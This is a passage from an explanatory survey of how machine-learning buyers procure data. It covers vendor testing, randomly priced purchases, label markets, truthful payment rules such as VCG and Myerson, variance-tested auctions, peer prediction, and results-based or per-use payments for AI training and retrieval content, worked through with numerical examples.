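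They also give a rule for ending the pilot. The buyer keeps testing as long as doing so would raise B′ × (1 − ε), where B′ is the number of records it can still request and ε is the largest error it expects in any type's score. In their example, the buyer can request 500 records and has taken five of each of five types, so 475 remain. With ε at 0.29, the product is about 337. Cutting ε to 0.15 would take 47 more records, leaving 428, and raise the product to about 364, so the buyer should keep testing. This is a rule of thumb, with no proof that it leads to the most accurate model.

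In their other method, sequential selection, the buyer learns throughout by Thompson sampling. For each type, the buyer keeps a probability distribution for the novelty score, with every value equally likely at the start. In each round, the buyer draws one random value from each distribution, buys a small batch of the type with the highest draw, and updates that type's distribution. If 24 of the first 30 records are new, the distribution's average moves from 0.5 to 0.78. Types the buyer knows little about have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and are tested again.

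Sequential selection can also discard old results to handle data whose value falls. Li and colleagues varied how many rounds of results the method kept for each type of data. Keeping only the latest round worked best, though the differences were small.

The two methods reached similar accuracy. Estimation-and-allocation did better with 3,000 records and sequential selection with 20,000, with sequential selection pulling ahead when the number of records reached about 20% of the size of the dataset. When there are few records to request, sequential selection uses too many of them to learn about every type. A larger number lets it adjust when a type stops adding anything new, whereas estimation-and-allocation fixes its purchases in advance. Using novelty to guide purchases led to about the same accuracy as retraining after each purchase, in a tiny fraction of the time.

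### Random prices for sellers with private costs

So far the vendors have had known prices, but when a buyer collects records from individuals, each person has a private cost, which may be related to the data. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a drug company that buys patients' records to train a disease classifier. Patients who have the disease may want more money, in which case offering everyone the same low price would get the company mostly healthy people's records.

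In the paper's model, T sellers arrive one at a time, each with one record and a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest possible cost. The buyer announces a price for every possible record, and the seller looks up the price for its own. If the seller's cost is no higher than that price, it sells the record at that price. Otherwise the buyer learns only that the seller refused.

The price depends on how useful the record would be to the buyer's current model. The measure of usefulness, Δ, is the size of the gradient that the record would produce, scaled so that it is at most 1. A record the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so the buyer offers little for it. The buyer draws the price at random, so that a seller with cost c accepts with probability

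q = min{1, Δ/(K√c)}.

The buyer sets the constant K so that its budget lasts until the final seller. The table shows the chance of a sale when K = 2 and the highest possible cost is $100.

| Usefulness of the record (Δ) | Seller's cost $4 | Seller's cost $25 | Seller's cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Every record the model could learn from has some chance of being sold, even if its cost is high. The buyer can then correct for refusals by weighting each record it buys by 1/q, where q is that record's chance of being sold. Suppose 100 healthy patients each have a cost of $4, 100 patients with the disease each have a cost of $25, and every record has Δ = 0.5. All the healthy patients sell, but only about 50 of the patients with the disease do. Each of those 50 counts twice, so the two groups again have about equal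 weight in the data.

The square root comes from a trade-off between error and spending. A record with a low purchase probability q gets a large weight, which makes learning less stable, and the bound on the model's regret contains the sum of Δ²/q over all sellers. If the buyer could pay each seller exactly its cost c, its expected spending would be the sum of q × c. Minimising the first sum while holding the second fixed makes q proportional to Δ/√c. The buyer can produce these probabilities without knowing c by drawing prices at random.

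To compute the weight, the buyer needs the cost of each seller that accepts. Sellers can report it after the sale, when lying no longer changes what they are paid, but then they also have no financial incentive to tell the truth. Abernethy and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a hospital, could collect the costs and records first and then carry out the trades. Alternatively, each seller could lock in its cost cryptographically before seeing the price.

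### What the budget guarantees

Regret is the total loss of the buyer's successive models over all T arrivals, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. The budget B is in units of the highest cost, so a budget of $10,000 is B = 100 if the highest cost is $100. Let γ be the average of Δ√c over the sellers and m the average of Δ. The bounds below leave out constant factors, and the upper bounds can't fall below √T, the usual regret of a learner that sees every record.

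| What the buyer pays | Regret is at most | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's actual cost | γT/√B | γT/√B |
| The posted price | √(γm) × T/√B | γT/√B |

If the buyer pays sellers' actual costs, the two bounds match, so no method can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. Real sellers receive the posted price, which can exceed their costs. In the example with K = 2 and Δ = 0.5, a seller whose cost is $25 receives $75 on average when it sells. With posted prices, the bounds differ by a factor of √(m/γ), which is about 1.4 if every cost is a quarter of the maximum and about 3.2 if every cost is a hundredth of it. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether a better way of drawing prices could close this gap.

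*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* derives its lower bound from a coin-tossing problem. Suppose the sellers hold results from tosses of one coin, which lands heads with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and each result costs 1. The buyer needs about 1/ε² results to tell the two cases apart but can afford only B. If ε is about 1/√B, the buyer can't reliably tell which way the coin is biased, so it loses about 1/√B on each of the T predictions.

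The buyer averages all its successive models to get the final one. If records and sellers arrive in random order from one population, the final model's expected loss exceeds that of the best model by at most about √(γm)/√B or 1/√T, whichever is larger. Quadrupling the budget B therefore halves this bound until the 1/√T term, which depends on the number of sellers T, becomes the larger one. As the number of sellers grows, the average regret per seller can shrink towards zero even if the buyer can afford a shrinking fraction of the records.

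These guarantees assume that the model's loss is convex, as with linear classifiers, and that sellers can't fake their data. The only test used images of handwritten digits. The buyer also needs a rough estimate of γ or of the average cost, though in the simulations Abernethy and colleagues successfully adjusted K based on how fast the buyer was spending its budget.

### Markets for labels

In some markets, the buyer already has the inputs and lacks only the labels. An estate agent, for example, may know the size and location of thousands of houses but not their sale prices. Huang and Pinson propose an active learning market for this case in *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025). Active learning means choosing which examples to label by how much each would improve the model.

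The buyer states what it will pay for each unit of improvement in its model, and each seller states the least it will accept for a label. Under buyer-centred pricing, the price is the measured improvement from the label multiplied by the buyer's rate. Under seller-centred pricing, it is the seller's stated minimum. The buyer stops buying when it has spent its budget or its model has improved enough.

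Huang and Pinson test two ways of choosing which labels to buy. The variance-based method picks the example whose prediction is least certain, such as a house unlike any whose price the buyer already knows. The committee method trains several models on random resamples of the buyer's data and picks the example on which they disagree most. In the first test, on house sales in Taiwan, they aimed to make the estimated effects of features such as age and location 20% more precise.

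| How the buyer chose labels | Labels | Improvement | Spent, buyer-centred | Spent, seller-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 11 | 21.2% | £10.56 | £4.56 |
| Committee | 10 | 20.2% | £10.08 | £3.89 |
| At random | 20 | 20.0% | £9.98 | £10.08 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | 20.7% | £10.31 | £7.96 |

Under buyer-centred pricing, every method cost about £10, because the buyer pays a fixed rate for improvement. Choosing labels well reduced the number bought but saved no money, and the sellers of the most informative labels earned more. Under seller-centred pricing, the buyer kept the saving. Over 50 random splits of the data, the variance method gained clearly more per label than random buying, but the committee method's lead could have been due to chance.

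The second test, which forecast a building's energy use from another building's data, went less well. At a seller-centred price of £30 a label, £1,200 bought 40 labels under every method. Random buying reduced the error by 12.7%, the committee method by 11.4% and the variance method by 11.1%. This is probably because the selective methods pick out unusual cases, whereas a forecast's error depends mostly on ordinary ones. Under buyer-centred pricing, labels that didn't help were free, so the same budget bought between 90 and 159 labels, and all three methods cut the error by about 17%.

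Each pricing rule puts the risk on one side. Under buyer-centred pricing, the seller delivers its label before the buyer decides what it was worth. Under seller-centred pricing, the buyer pays even for labels that turn out to be useless. Huang and Pinson argue that sellers have no reason to overstate their asks because a higher ask makes a sale less likely. But a seller whose label is clearly valuable could ask for more and still sell it. (The next section covers auctions that remove this incentive.)

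Huang and Pinson (2026), in *QueryMarket*, extend the idea to labels that arrive one at a time and expire if the buyer doesn't take them. The buyer's budget grows by a small amount at each step, and older data gradually counts for less. The buyer purchases a label only if it passes three checks:

- the model's uncertainty about the example is in roughly the top 15% of recent examples
- the label's estimated value is at least the seller's ask
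- the buyer has enough money at that moment

The estimated value is the buyer's rate multiplied by log(1 + u/λ), where u measures the model's uncertainty about the example and λ, a number just below 1, sets how quickly old data loses weight. If λ were 1, old data would keep its full weight and the logarithm would be twice the information gain described in an earlier section, so the buyer can likewise compute it before seeing the label.

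In a simulation with seller-centred pricing, QueryMarket's rule had the lowest error. It bought 79 labels for £90, while a greedy buyer that took every label it could afford bought 97 for £108.50. With buyer-centred pricing, the greedy buyer had the lowest error, buying 17,000 labels for £10.19, but this result is misleading because real sellers would have refused almost all of these trades. The greedy buyer paid about £0.0006 a label when sellers typically asked about £2.20, and its published procedure checks only that it can afford its own bid, not that the seller would accept it.

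In the other test, each method spent about £46 on labels to forecast a solar site's output 15 minutes ahead. Under buyer-centred pricing, QueryMarket's rule bought 47 labels and the greedy buyer 662. Under seller-centred pricing, they bought 458 and 576. QueryMarket's rule finished with the lowest error in both cases, although the other methods sometimes had lower error while spending was still low. This is better evidence for the rule because, under buyer-centred pricing, the greedy buyer again had the advantage of paying less than sellers typically asked. The labels were real measurements, but the asking prices were random numbers, as were the sellers' costs in the test by Abernethy and colleagues.

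### When to stop

A buyer should stop testing once the results can no longer change enough purchases to pay for the tests. Another test of a vendor is worth at most roughly the amount by which the vendor's index exceeds the leader's average gain, multiplied by the number of batches left. In the example with fixed values, B's index is about $5,380 when four batches are left, which is about $380 above A's average, so a test could be worth up to about $1,530. It would cost $1,250, which is $250 for retraining plus the $1,000 by which a batch from B falls short of one from A. With three batches left, the limit is about $1,160, which is less than the test would cost, so the buyer should stop retraining after each purchase and spend the rest of the budget on A.

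The buyer should stop buying from a vendor when that vendor's index falls below the price of a batch plus the cost of testing it, which is $2,250 here. Suppose a new vendor's batches bring an average gain of $500, and the buyer has bought about 30 batches across all vendors. After two batches from the new vendor, its index is about $2,340, so the buyer tries a third. The index then falls to about $2,010, and the buyer drops the vendor.

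*Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) studies a similar rule for a buyer that can always find a new source. The buyer compares a source's index with a threshold that allows for the fall in value with each purchase. If the index is too low, the buyer drops the source for good and tries another. If value can fall by up to ϱ per purchase, on a scale from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a regret much below the larger of ϱ^(1/3) × T and √T, where T is the number of batches bought. Falling value therefore starts to raise this limit once ϱ exceeds about T^(−3/2), or 0.003 for 50 batches. A fall of $100 on a batch worth $5,000 is 0.02, which is above that level.

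When successive batches fall in value, the buyer may do best to leave part of its budget unspent. In the example where each batch is worth $100 less than the last, it should stop after 28 batches from A and 18 from B, with $8,000 left, because the next batch from either vendor is worth $2,200 but costs $2,250 including its test. A buyer that judges vendors by the average of their last five batches would stop about three batches too late with each, even with perfect measurements, because that average is $300 higher than the value of the next batch. Estimating the next batch's value by extending the recent trend would remove the delay, but the estimate would be noisier.

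## Paying sellers who know their own costs and quality

A seller usually knows better than the buyer what its data cost to collect and how good the data is, and what it reports depends on how the buyer will pay. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025; first titled *From Fairness to Truthfulness*) shows that paying by leave-one-out or Shapley values rewards sellers for misreporting their costs, even though it seems fair because these values measure each source's contribution.

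### Why a good measure can be a bad payment

In this model, each seller reports its cost, and the buyer buys the amounts of data that maximise the value of its improved model minus the reported costs. A seller's leave-one-out payment is the value of that improved model minus the value of the model the buyer would get from its best purchase without that seller.

Suppose a buyer deals with two sellers, and a total of Q thousand records is worth 24Q − Q² thousand dollars to the buyer. Supplying x thousand records costs a seller c × x² thousand dollars, because each further record is harder to find. The cost factor c is 1 for both sellers, but the buyer doesn't know that. If both report honestly, the buyer takes 4,000 records from each, worth $128,000 in total. Without seller 1, it would take 6,000 from seller 2, worth $108,000. Seller 1 receives the difference of $20,000, which leaves a profit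 of $4,000 after its cost of $16,000.

If seller 1 claims a cost factor of 2, the buyer takes only 2,400 records from it and 4,800 from seller 2. Seller 1's payment falls by $7,040, but its real cost falls by $10,240, so its profit rises to $7,200. The table shows the results for other claimed cost factors. Its last column uses the VCG payment, which the next part explains.

| Cost factor seller 1 reports | Records it sells | Its real cost | Profit, leave-one-out payment | Profit, VCG payment |
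|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,000 | $36,000 | −$9,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 (true) | 4,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | $9,000 | $6,750 | $22,500 |
| 2 | 2,400 | $5,760 | $7,200 | $20,160 |
| 3 | 1,714 | $2,939 | $6,612 | $16,163 |

The exaggeration pays because the buyer replaces some of seller 1's records with seller 2's. The 800 extra records keep the model's performance up, and the leave-one-out payment credits seller 1 for that performance without deducting the cost of those records.

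Fan and colleagues prove this for any number of sellers. Let c be a seller's real cost factor, ĉ the one it reports, and f the amount of data it supplies, measured so that its cost is c × f (in the example, f is x²). As ĉ rises, the seller's profit changes at the rate

(ĉ − c) × f′ + Σ ĉₖfₖ′,

where the sum runs over the other sellers and a prime marks the change in an amount as ĉ rises. At an honest report the first term is zero. The second term is generally not, because a change in one seller's report changes how much the buyer takes from the others.

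Shapley payments also reward sellers for exaggerating their costs. If the buyer shares out 40% of the $128,000, the same share as in the earlier Shapley example, each honest seller receives $25,600. Seller 1 could raise its profit from $9,600 to about $12,900 by reporting a cost factor of about 1.8.

In a simulation by Fan and colleagues, a buyer estimated an average by combining three sellers' noisy estimates. One seller, whose true cost factor was 5, earned most by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The market as a whole lost little, with an inefficiency measure (where 1 means no loss) of 1.02 for leave-one-out and 1.08 for Shapley. The 1.02 is probably too low, because the published calculation uses a report of 6 instead of 9, and the loss can only grow as a report moves further from the truth.

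Scores can also mislead a buyer when every seller is honest. In the earlier example, where two of the three sources were identical, both leave-one-out and Shapley ranked the third source first. A buyer that could afford only one source and followed either ranking would gain 6 points instead of 10. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues prove in *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* that duplicates can make choices based on such scores arbitrarily worse than the best choice, even when the returns to data diminish steadily.

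### Myerson and VCG payments

Fan and colleagues adapt two older payment rules under which honesty is a seller's best strategy. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment is the seller's effect on everyone else. If V is the value of the buyer's model and C the other sellers' reported costs, seller j receives

(V − C with j) − (V − C without j).

In the example, the payment to seller 1 is ($128,000 − $16,000) − ($108,000 − $36,000), or $40,000. Seller 1's profit is $24,000, which is what its presence adds to the combined gain of the buyer and both sellers. Seller 1 can't affect what the others would gain without it, so it earns most when the buyer makes the purchase that is best given everyone's real costs. An honest report from seller 1 leads the buyer to make that purchase.

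The Myerson payment covers the seller's reported cost and adds a bonus:

ĉ × f(ĉ) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from ĉ to infinity.

Here f(u) is the amount the buyer would take if the seller reported u. In the example, f(u) is 144/(2u + 1)² if seller 2 reports honestly, so the payment is $16,000 + $24,000, again $40,000. If seller 1 reports 2 instead of 1, it loses the part of the bonus that comes from values of u between 1 and 2, which is $9,600. It also gains a markup of $5,760 on the smaller amount it still sells, but it still ends up $3,840 worse off. The markup never makes up for the lost bonus as long as a higher report never leads the buyer to take more data.

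Fan and colleagues prove that the two payments are equal when the buyer maximises the combined gain and nothing restricts how much it takes from each seller. When a seller's reported cost factor rises slightly, the greatest possible combined gain falls at the rate f. Adding up those falls until the seller drops out gives both the Myerson bonus and the VCG profit. In another simulation, a developer mixed text from several sellers for training, and the shares had to add up to 100%. Fan and colleagues report that the payments ranked as their theory predicts, with Myerson lowest. But by the same argument, the two payments should be equal here too, so any gap may come from integrating only up to a finite cost.

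The buyer pays less under Myerson's rule if it knows a ceiling on sellers' costs. If no seller's cost factor exceeds 3, the integral can stop there, and seller 1's payment falls from $40,000 to about $29,700 without giving the seller a reason to lie. Fan and colleagues prove that, for a given way of choosing purchases, no truthful payment rule that protects sellers from losses can cost the buyer less than Myerson's.

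A different payment rule can cost the buyer less. With the $40,000 payments, the buyer keeps $48,000 of the $128,000. If it paid by leave-one-out instead and the sellers knew each other's costs, each would report a cost factor of about 1.62, and the buyer would keep about $63,000, although the combined gain would be smaller. A buyer can get some of this saving under truthful rules by also changing what it buys. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) ranks sellers by virtual cost, which is a seller's cost plus an allowance for the bonuses the buyer must pay cheaper sellers as a result of buying from that seller. If cost factors are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, the virtual cost of c is 2c − 1, so a seller reporting 2 is ranked as if its cost factor were 3. The buyer takes less from expensive sellers and pays smaller bonuses to cheap ones, but it also passes up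 some worthwhile data.

Both rules need information that the buyer may not have. To work out seller 1's payment, the buyer must know what 6,000 records from seller 2 would be worth, although it bought only 4,000. For a real model, that means a forecast or another training run for each seller. The total can also exceed what the data is worth. Suppose speech recordings and transcripts are worth $100,000 together and nothing apart, and each costs its seller $20,000. VCG pays each seller $80,000, so the buyer loses $60,000. Fan and colleagues show that the buyer is safe when returns diminish, but leave open how to protect it when datasets complement each other. They also prove that if the buyer's own value is secret, no rule can always be truthful and efficient while covering its own payments and leaving nobody worse off. (A later section covers charging buyers in a marketplace.)

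### Auctioning information when quality is secret

So far the sellers have kept only their costs secret. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates design an auction for sellers whose data also differs in quality. The buyer wants to estimate a quantity, such as an average delivery time. If a seller's samples have error variance V, an estimate from n of them has an expected squared error of V/n. The buyer minimises β × V/n plus what it pays, where the accuracy weight β is the buyer's cost per unit of squared error.

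Each seller states a price per sample. The buyer multiplies that price by V to get a score, the price of a unit of information, and the lowest score wins. If s is the second-lowest score, the winner receives s/V per sample and sells √β × V/√s samples.

Suppose β is 9,000,000. Seller 1 has a variance of 4 and a cost of $1 a sample, so its score is 4. Seller 2 has a variance of 1 and a cost of $9 a sample, so its score is 9. Seller 1 wins, although its samples are noisier. It receives 9/4, or $2.25, per sample and sells 3,000 × 4/3 = 4,000 samples, for $9,000 in total. Its profit is $5,000. The squared error is 0.001, which costs the buyer another $9,000.

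If the buyer knows both variances, seller 1 has no reason to overstate its cost, just as in the earlier second-price example with three equally useful datasets. But if the buyer had also known the costs, it could have bought 6,000 samples at $1 each and had a total cost of $12,000 instead of $18,000. The gap would be smaller with a closer rival. If seller 2's score were 5 instead of 9, the total would be about $13,400.

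The auction fails if the buyer cannot check the variance that sellers report. If seller 1 claims a variance of 1, it sells 1,000 samples at $9 each. Its revenue is still $9,000, but its cost falls to $1,000, so its profit rises to $8,000. The squared error quadruples to 0.004, which raises the buyer's total cost from $18,000 to $45,000. If seller 1 is honest, seller 2 could win by claiming a variance of 0.4. It would then sell 600 samples at $10 each and make a profit of $600.

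The same scoring also works for some learning curves. In the accuracy formula used earlier, 0.90 − 2/√n, the error falls as (V/n)^(1/2) with V = 4. At $50,000 per point of accuracy and the same rival score of 9, the buyer would take about 17,000 records from seller 1, still at $2.25 each. But the buyer would have to know that the data follows such a curve and how to measure V for it.

### Testing the delivered data

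The remedy in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* is to measure the variance of the samples that arrive. If the measured variance is higher than the claimed one, the buyer voids the contract and pays nothing, although the seller has already borne its costs. Used as it stands, this test would fail an honest seller about half the time by chance. The lenient version therefore subtracts a safety margin from the measured variance S²:

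S² − z√(m₄ − S⁴)/√n.

Here m₄ is the average fourth power of the samples' distance from their mean, and z is 1.645 if the buyer accepts a 5% chance of failing an honest seller. With 4,000 samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 4, the margin is about 0.15. The table shows what seller 1 could expect from different claims.

| Claimed variance | Samples sold | Chance of passing | Profit without a test | Expected profit with the test |
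|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | About 0% | $8,000 | −$1,000 |
| 3.8 | 3,800 | 29% | $5,200 | −$1,200 |
| 3.9 | 3,900 | 71% | $5,100 | $2,500 |
| 4 (true) | 4,000 | 95.5% | $5,000 | $4,600 |
| 4.09 | 4,090 | 99.7% | $4,910 | $4,900 |

The $3,000 gain from lying disappears. Seller 1 now does best by claiming a variance slightly above the true one, which requires a few extra samples but makes failure unlikely. Under the stricter test without a margin, its best claim would be about 4.24.

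Hu and colleagues first prove that honesty would be every seller's best strategy if the buyer could learn the exact variance after delivery. Their main theorem covers the case where the buyer has only a noisy test. Each seller then has a nearly honest report, with a slightly cautious variance and a small markup on cost, that leaves it no worse off on average than staying out. No other report can beat this one by more than a small margin, whatever the other sellers do. The caution, the markup and the margin all shrink roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer might order, so raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts all three by a factor of about eight.

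As the buyer orders more, the possible gain from lying shrinks as a share of the payment, but the guaranteed limit on that gain in dollars grows. Testing also doesn't remove the buyer's $6,000 loss from weak competition in the example.

Hu and colleagues simulated the auction with CIFAR-10H, a collection of small pictures that many people have labelled. The buyer wanted to know how often its classifier agreed with a human. The ten sellers supplied between two and ten independent labels per picture, a number that a seller can inflate by reusing labels. Without a test, the seller they studied did best by claiming as many as possible. With either test, its best claim was close to the truth, and got closer as the accuracy weight rose. The best claim approached the truth faster under the lenient test, and more sellers found it worthwhile to take part. The other sellers were honest and the seller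 under study reported its real cost, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when everyone lies at once.

In the analysis, the buyer keeps the data when a seller fails the test. A real buyer would then profit from failing honest sellers, so someone else should run the test.

### Checking sellers against one another

The variance test assumes that the delivered samples are real. A seller who invents 1,000 tightly clustered numbers will pass it. Peer prediction guards against invented data by comparing each seller's data with everyone else's.

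Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, pay each seller according to how much its data reveals about the other sellers' data. If the others are honest, a seller that alters its records can destroy such information but can't add to it. For each pair of datasets A and B, the buyer works out how likely each possible answer θ is and computes

Σ P(θ given A) × P(θ given B) / P(θ),

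where the sum runs over the possible answers. The score is the logarithm of this figure.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and two sellers hold trial results that each point to the right answer 80% of the time. Seller A's results suggest that the drug works. If B's results agree, A scores log 1.36, or 0.31, and if they disagree, A scores log 0.64, or −0.45. They agree 68% of the time, so A averages 0.066 by delivering its results honestly. Delivering three copies would make A's evidence look 98% certain but cut its average score to 0.033, because A would lose more when B disagreed. Reversing the results would lower the average to −0.205. The buyer can add a fixed fee so that no payment is negative.

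The method has demanding assumptions. The datasets must be independent given the true answer, and the buyer needs an agreed prior probability for each answer. The buyer must also verify sellers' identities so that nobody submits twice under two names. Basic truthfulness is a weak guarantee because it only means that sellers can't gain by lying, which is also true of a flat fee. Chen, Shen and Zheng therefore add a stronger condition, which some kinds of data satisfy, that a seller expects a strictly lower payment if its report would lead the buyer to a wrong estimate.

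*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer assumptions about the data. For each seller, the buyer picks a random record from the other sellers, say a delivery time of 6 days, and finds the share of their remaining records at or below it. The buyer then uses the seller's own data to predict that share, and the penalty is the square of the prediction error. If the true share is 55% and the prediction is 53%, the penalty is 0.02², or 0.0004. If the seller invents data that leads to a prediction of 70%, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225.

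The expected penalty for genuine data also shrinks as the seller submits more of it. If the other sellers hold about 10,000 records, the expected penalty is at most 0.0025 for an honest seller with 100 records and about 0.0007 for one with 400. For text and images, the buyer compares numerical features of the records instead. In experiments, submissions padded with output from image generators and language models received larger penalties than honest ones. In the practical version, which doesn't need an agreed model of the data, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, though the approximation improves with more data.

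Under both methods, honesty is a seller's best strategy only if the other sellers are honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy) proves that, in its setting, no useful mechanism can make honesty the best strategy regardless of what the other sellers do.

### Where the methods fail

The variance test does not detect copies within a dataset. If seller 1 collects 1,000 genuine samples and delivers each four times, the measured variance is still about 4. The seller passes the lenient test about 80% of the time and expects a profit of about $6,200, more than the $4,600 it would make honestly. The buyer pays for 4,000 samples but gets the information in only 1,000, so it should also count distinct records.

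Peer prediction fails when sellers share the same errors. Suppose three of four sellers label customer reviews with the same chatbot, which marks sarcastic complaints as praise. Their labels agree, so the fourth seller, which paid people to read the reviews, gets the lowest score. Chen, Shen and Zheng advise the buyer to model such common causes or leave out the parts of the data they affect, but the buyer has to know about them first. The method of Clinton and colleagues also assumes that all sellers draw their data from the same population. A hospital that sees many rare cases would look dishonest next to ordinary clinics, although its data may be worth more.

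Paying by test score gives sellers a reason to include the test's answers in their data, which is the contamination problem described earlier. On a 1,000-question test, supplying the answers to 30 questions the model gets wrong could raise its score by three points, worth up to $150,000 at $50,000 a point. Even if the test doesn't leak, an unrepresentative test set encourages sellers to skew their data towards it, as Chen, Shen and Zheng point out. Myerson and VCG payments don't prevent this, because they reward sellers for reporting their costs honestly and take the measured value as given.

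With a single seller, there is no second score, so Hu and colleagues use a fixed ceiling instead. If seller 2 drops out and the ceiling is 25, seller 1 sells 2,400 samples at $6.25 and makes a profit of $12,600. Seller 1 still has no reason to overstate its cost, but the price now depends on a ceiling the buyer had to guess. With a ceiling of 4, the buyer would have bought 6,000 samples at $1, and with a lower ceiling, none. The buyer could instead tie the payment to how well the trained model performs, which the next section covers.

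## Making payment depend on results

A buyer that doubts whether a dataset will help can pay part of the price after it has trained on the data and measured the gain. The seller then shares the risk that the data turns out to be useless. Such contingent payments include milestone bonuses, refunds, payments per use and shares of revenue.

### A flat fee compared with a bonus

Suppose a buyer sees a 60% chance that 30,000 new records will raise its model's score by one point, worth $50,000, and a 40% chance that they will add nothing. Collecting them costs the seller $10,000. The buyer can pay a flat fee of $20,000, or $8,000 up front plus a $20,000 bonus if the score rises by at least half a point. Either way, it pays $20,000 on average.

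| | Data helps (60%) | Data does not help (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's profit, flat fee | $30,000 | −$20,000 | $10,000 |
| Buyer's profit, fee plus bonus | $22,000 | −$8,000 | $10,000 |
| Seller's profit, flat fee | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Seller's profit, fee plus bonus | $18,000 | −$2,000 | $10,000 |

Under the flat fee, the buyer bears all the risk that the data does not help, while the bonus contract makes the seller lose money too when the data fails. A laboratory that buys hundreds of datasets can absorb failures that would ruin a small supplier, so it may make sense for the laboratory to pay small suppliers a flat fee.

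If sellers know how good their data will be, the bonus also discourages them from collecting useless data. A seller that expects its records to be useless would collect them for $20,000, but it would not spend $10,000 collecting them to receive $8,000. The bonus does not deter the owner of an existing archive, who has already spent the money and would take the $8,000.

Measurement error weakens this effect. If scores vary between training runs as much as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of 0.5 points), useless records will appear to add at least half a point in 24% of single comparisons. A seller of useless records would then expect about $12,800 and accept the offer. With four runs with the records and four without, that share falls to 8% and the expected payment to about $9,600, so the seller would decline. But at $1,000 a run, the tests cost $8,000, and the buyer earns about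 $9,300 per seller it approaches, less than the $10,000 it earns with a flat fee. At $100 a run, it would earn about $13,700.

Bonuses also cost more when the buyer cannot see how hard the seller works. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies buyers who commission experts to produce and check specialised data. If the buyer cannot observe the expert's search, the buyer has to reward discoveries, and the expert's expected payment exceeds the cost of the search. Suppose an expert looks for faults in a set of test questions. A quick search costs the expert $100 and finds a fault 40% of the time, while a thorough one costs $300 and finds a fault 60% of the time. To make the thorough search worth the extra $200 to the expert, the buyer has to offer $1,000 for finding a fault. The expert then expects to receive $600 for a search that costs $300.

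A refund can produce the same payments as a bonus. The buyer in the first example could pay $28,000 at the start and get $20,000 back if the gain does not appear. With a refund, the seller holds the money during any dispute. A revenue share avoids measuring the gain, but the payment depends only weakly on the data's value. If a product brings in $1 million, a 2% share pays $20,000 whether the data helped or not.

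### Training and retrieval

Public contracts for training data rarely contain any of these terms. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected, three have recurring payments and six mention sharing revenue with the people who created the data. Only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500. Jia and colleagues' summary of payment terms has no category for a bonus or refund tied to a model's score, though private contracts may contain such clauses. Surge AI's offer to let trusted laboratories pay only if a dataset improves their results comes closest to a refund.

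Some revenue-sharing deals give creators a share of the licence fee. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) cites the Contributor Fund run by Shutterstock, a stock-image company, for creators whose work it licenses as data. Creators paid from licensing income earn more when the company sells more licences, even if the images don't improve a buyer's model.

Payment that varies with use is more common for content that an AI system retrieves when it answers a question than for training data. Each retrieval can leave an entry in the publisher's server log and in the AI company's records. Training on an article changes the model's parameters slightly, but leaves no record of which answers later draw on that article.

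Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is one such arrangement. *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (Microsoft, 2026) presents it as a way for AI developers to license premium content. Publishers set the terms, and developers license content for particular kinds of "grounding", which means basing a system's answers on documents it has looked up. Microsoft's key points, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace*, include payment "on delivered value" and usage reports for publishers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been expanding a pay-per-value scheme, although some critics are sceptical of it.

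In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective's payments depend on how a system uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, according to a passage quoted in a Nieman Lab item of the same title (Deck, 2026). Using an article to check a fact may earn a lower allocation than other uses.

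Payments per use can be tiny. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) covers a guide from Prebid, an online-advertising group. A big publisher can earn as much as $50 million a year by dealing directly with an AI company, but few smaller ones get such contracts. At $0.001 a page, a publisher would need 50 billion paid retrievals a year to earn as much.

A count of retrievals is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure value. A system may fetch ten articles and use one, or keep a copy of an article and use it in thousands of answers after a single request to the publisher's site. In the second case, only the AI company's own records show the use. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) objects that paying only for content that appears in answers leaves out the library behind them. It also reports that the large licensing agreements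 seem to be slowing down.

Royalties for training would have to be based on attribution, which estimates how much each source contributed to the trained model. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) suggests such royalties as an alternative or supplement to upfront deals, and notes that an AI laboratory could run the system internally. The laboratory would then calculate the royalties it owes.

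### When the buyer reports the gain

Paying by results is difficult mainly because the buyer runs the training and reports the gain. In the bonus example, a buyer that measures a gain of one point saves $20,000 by reporting 0.3 points.

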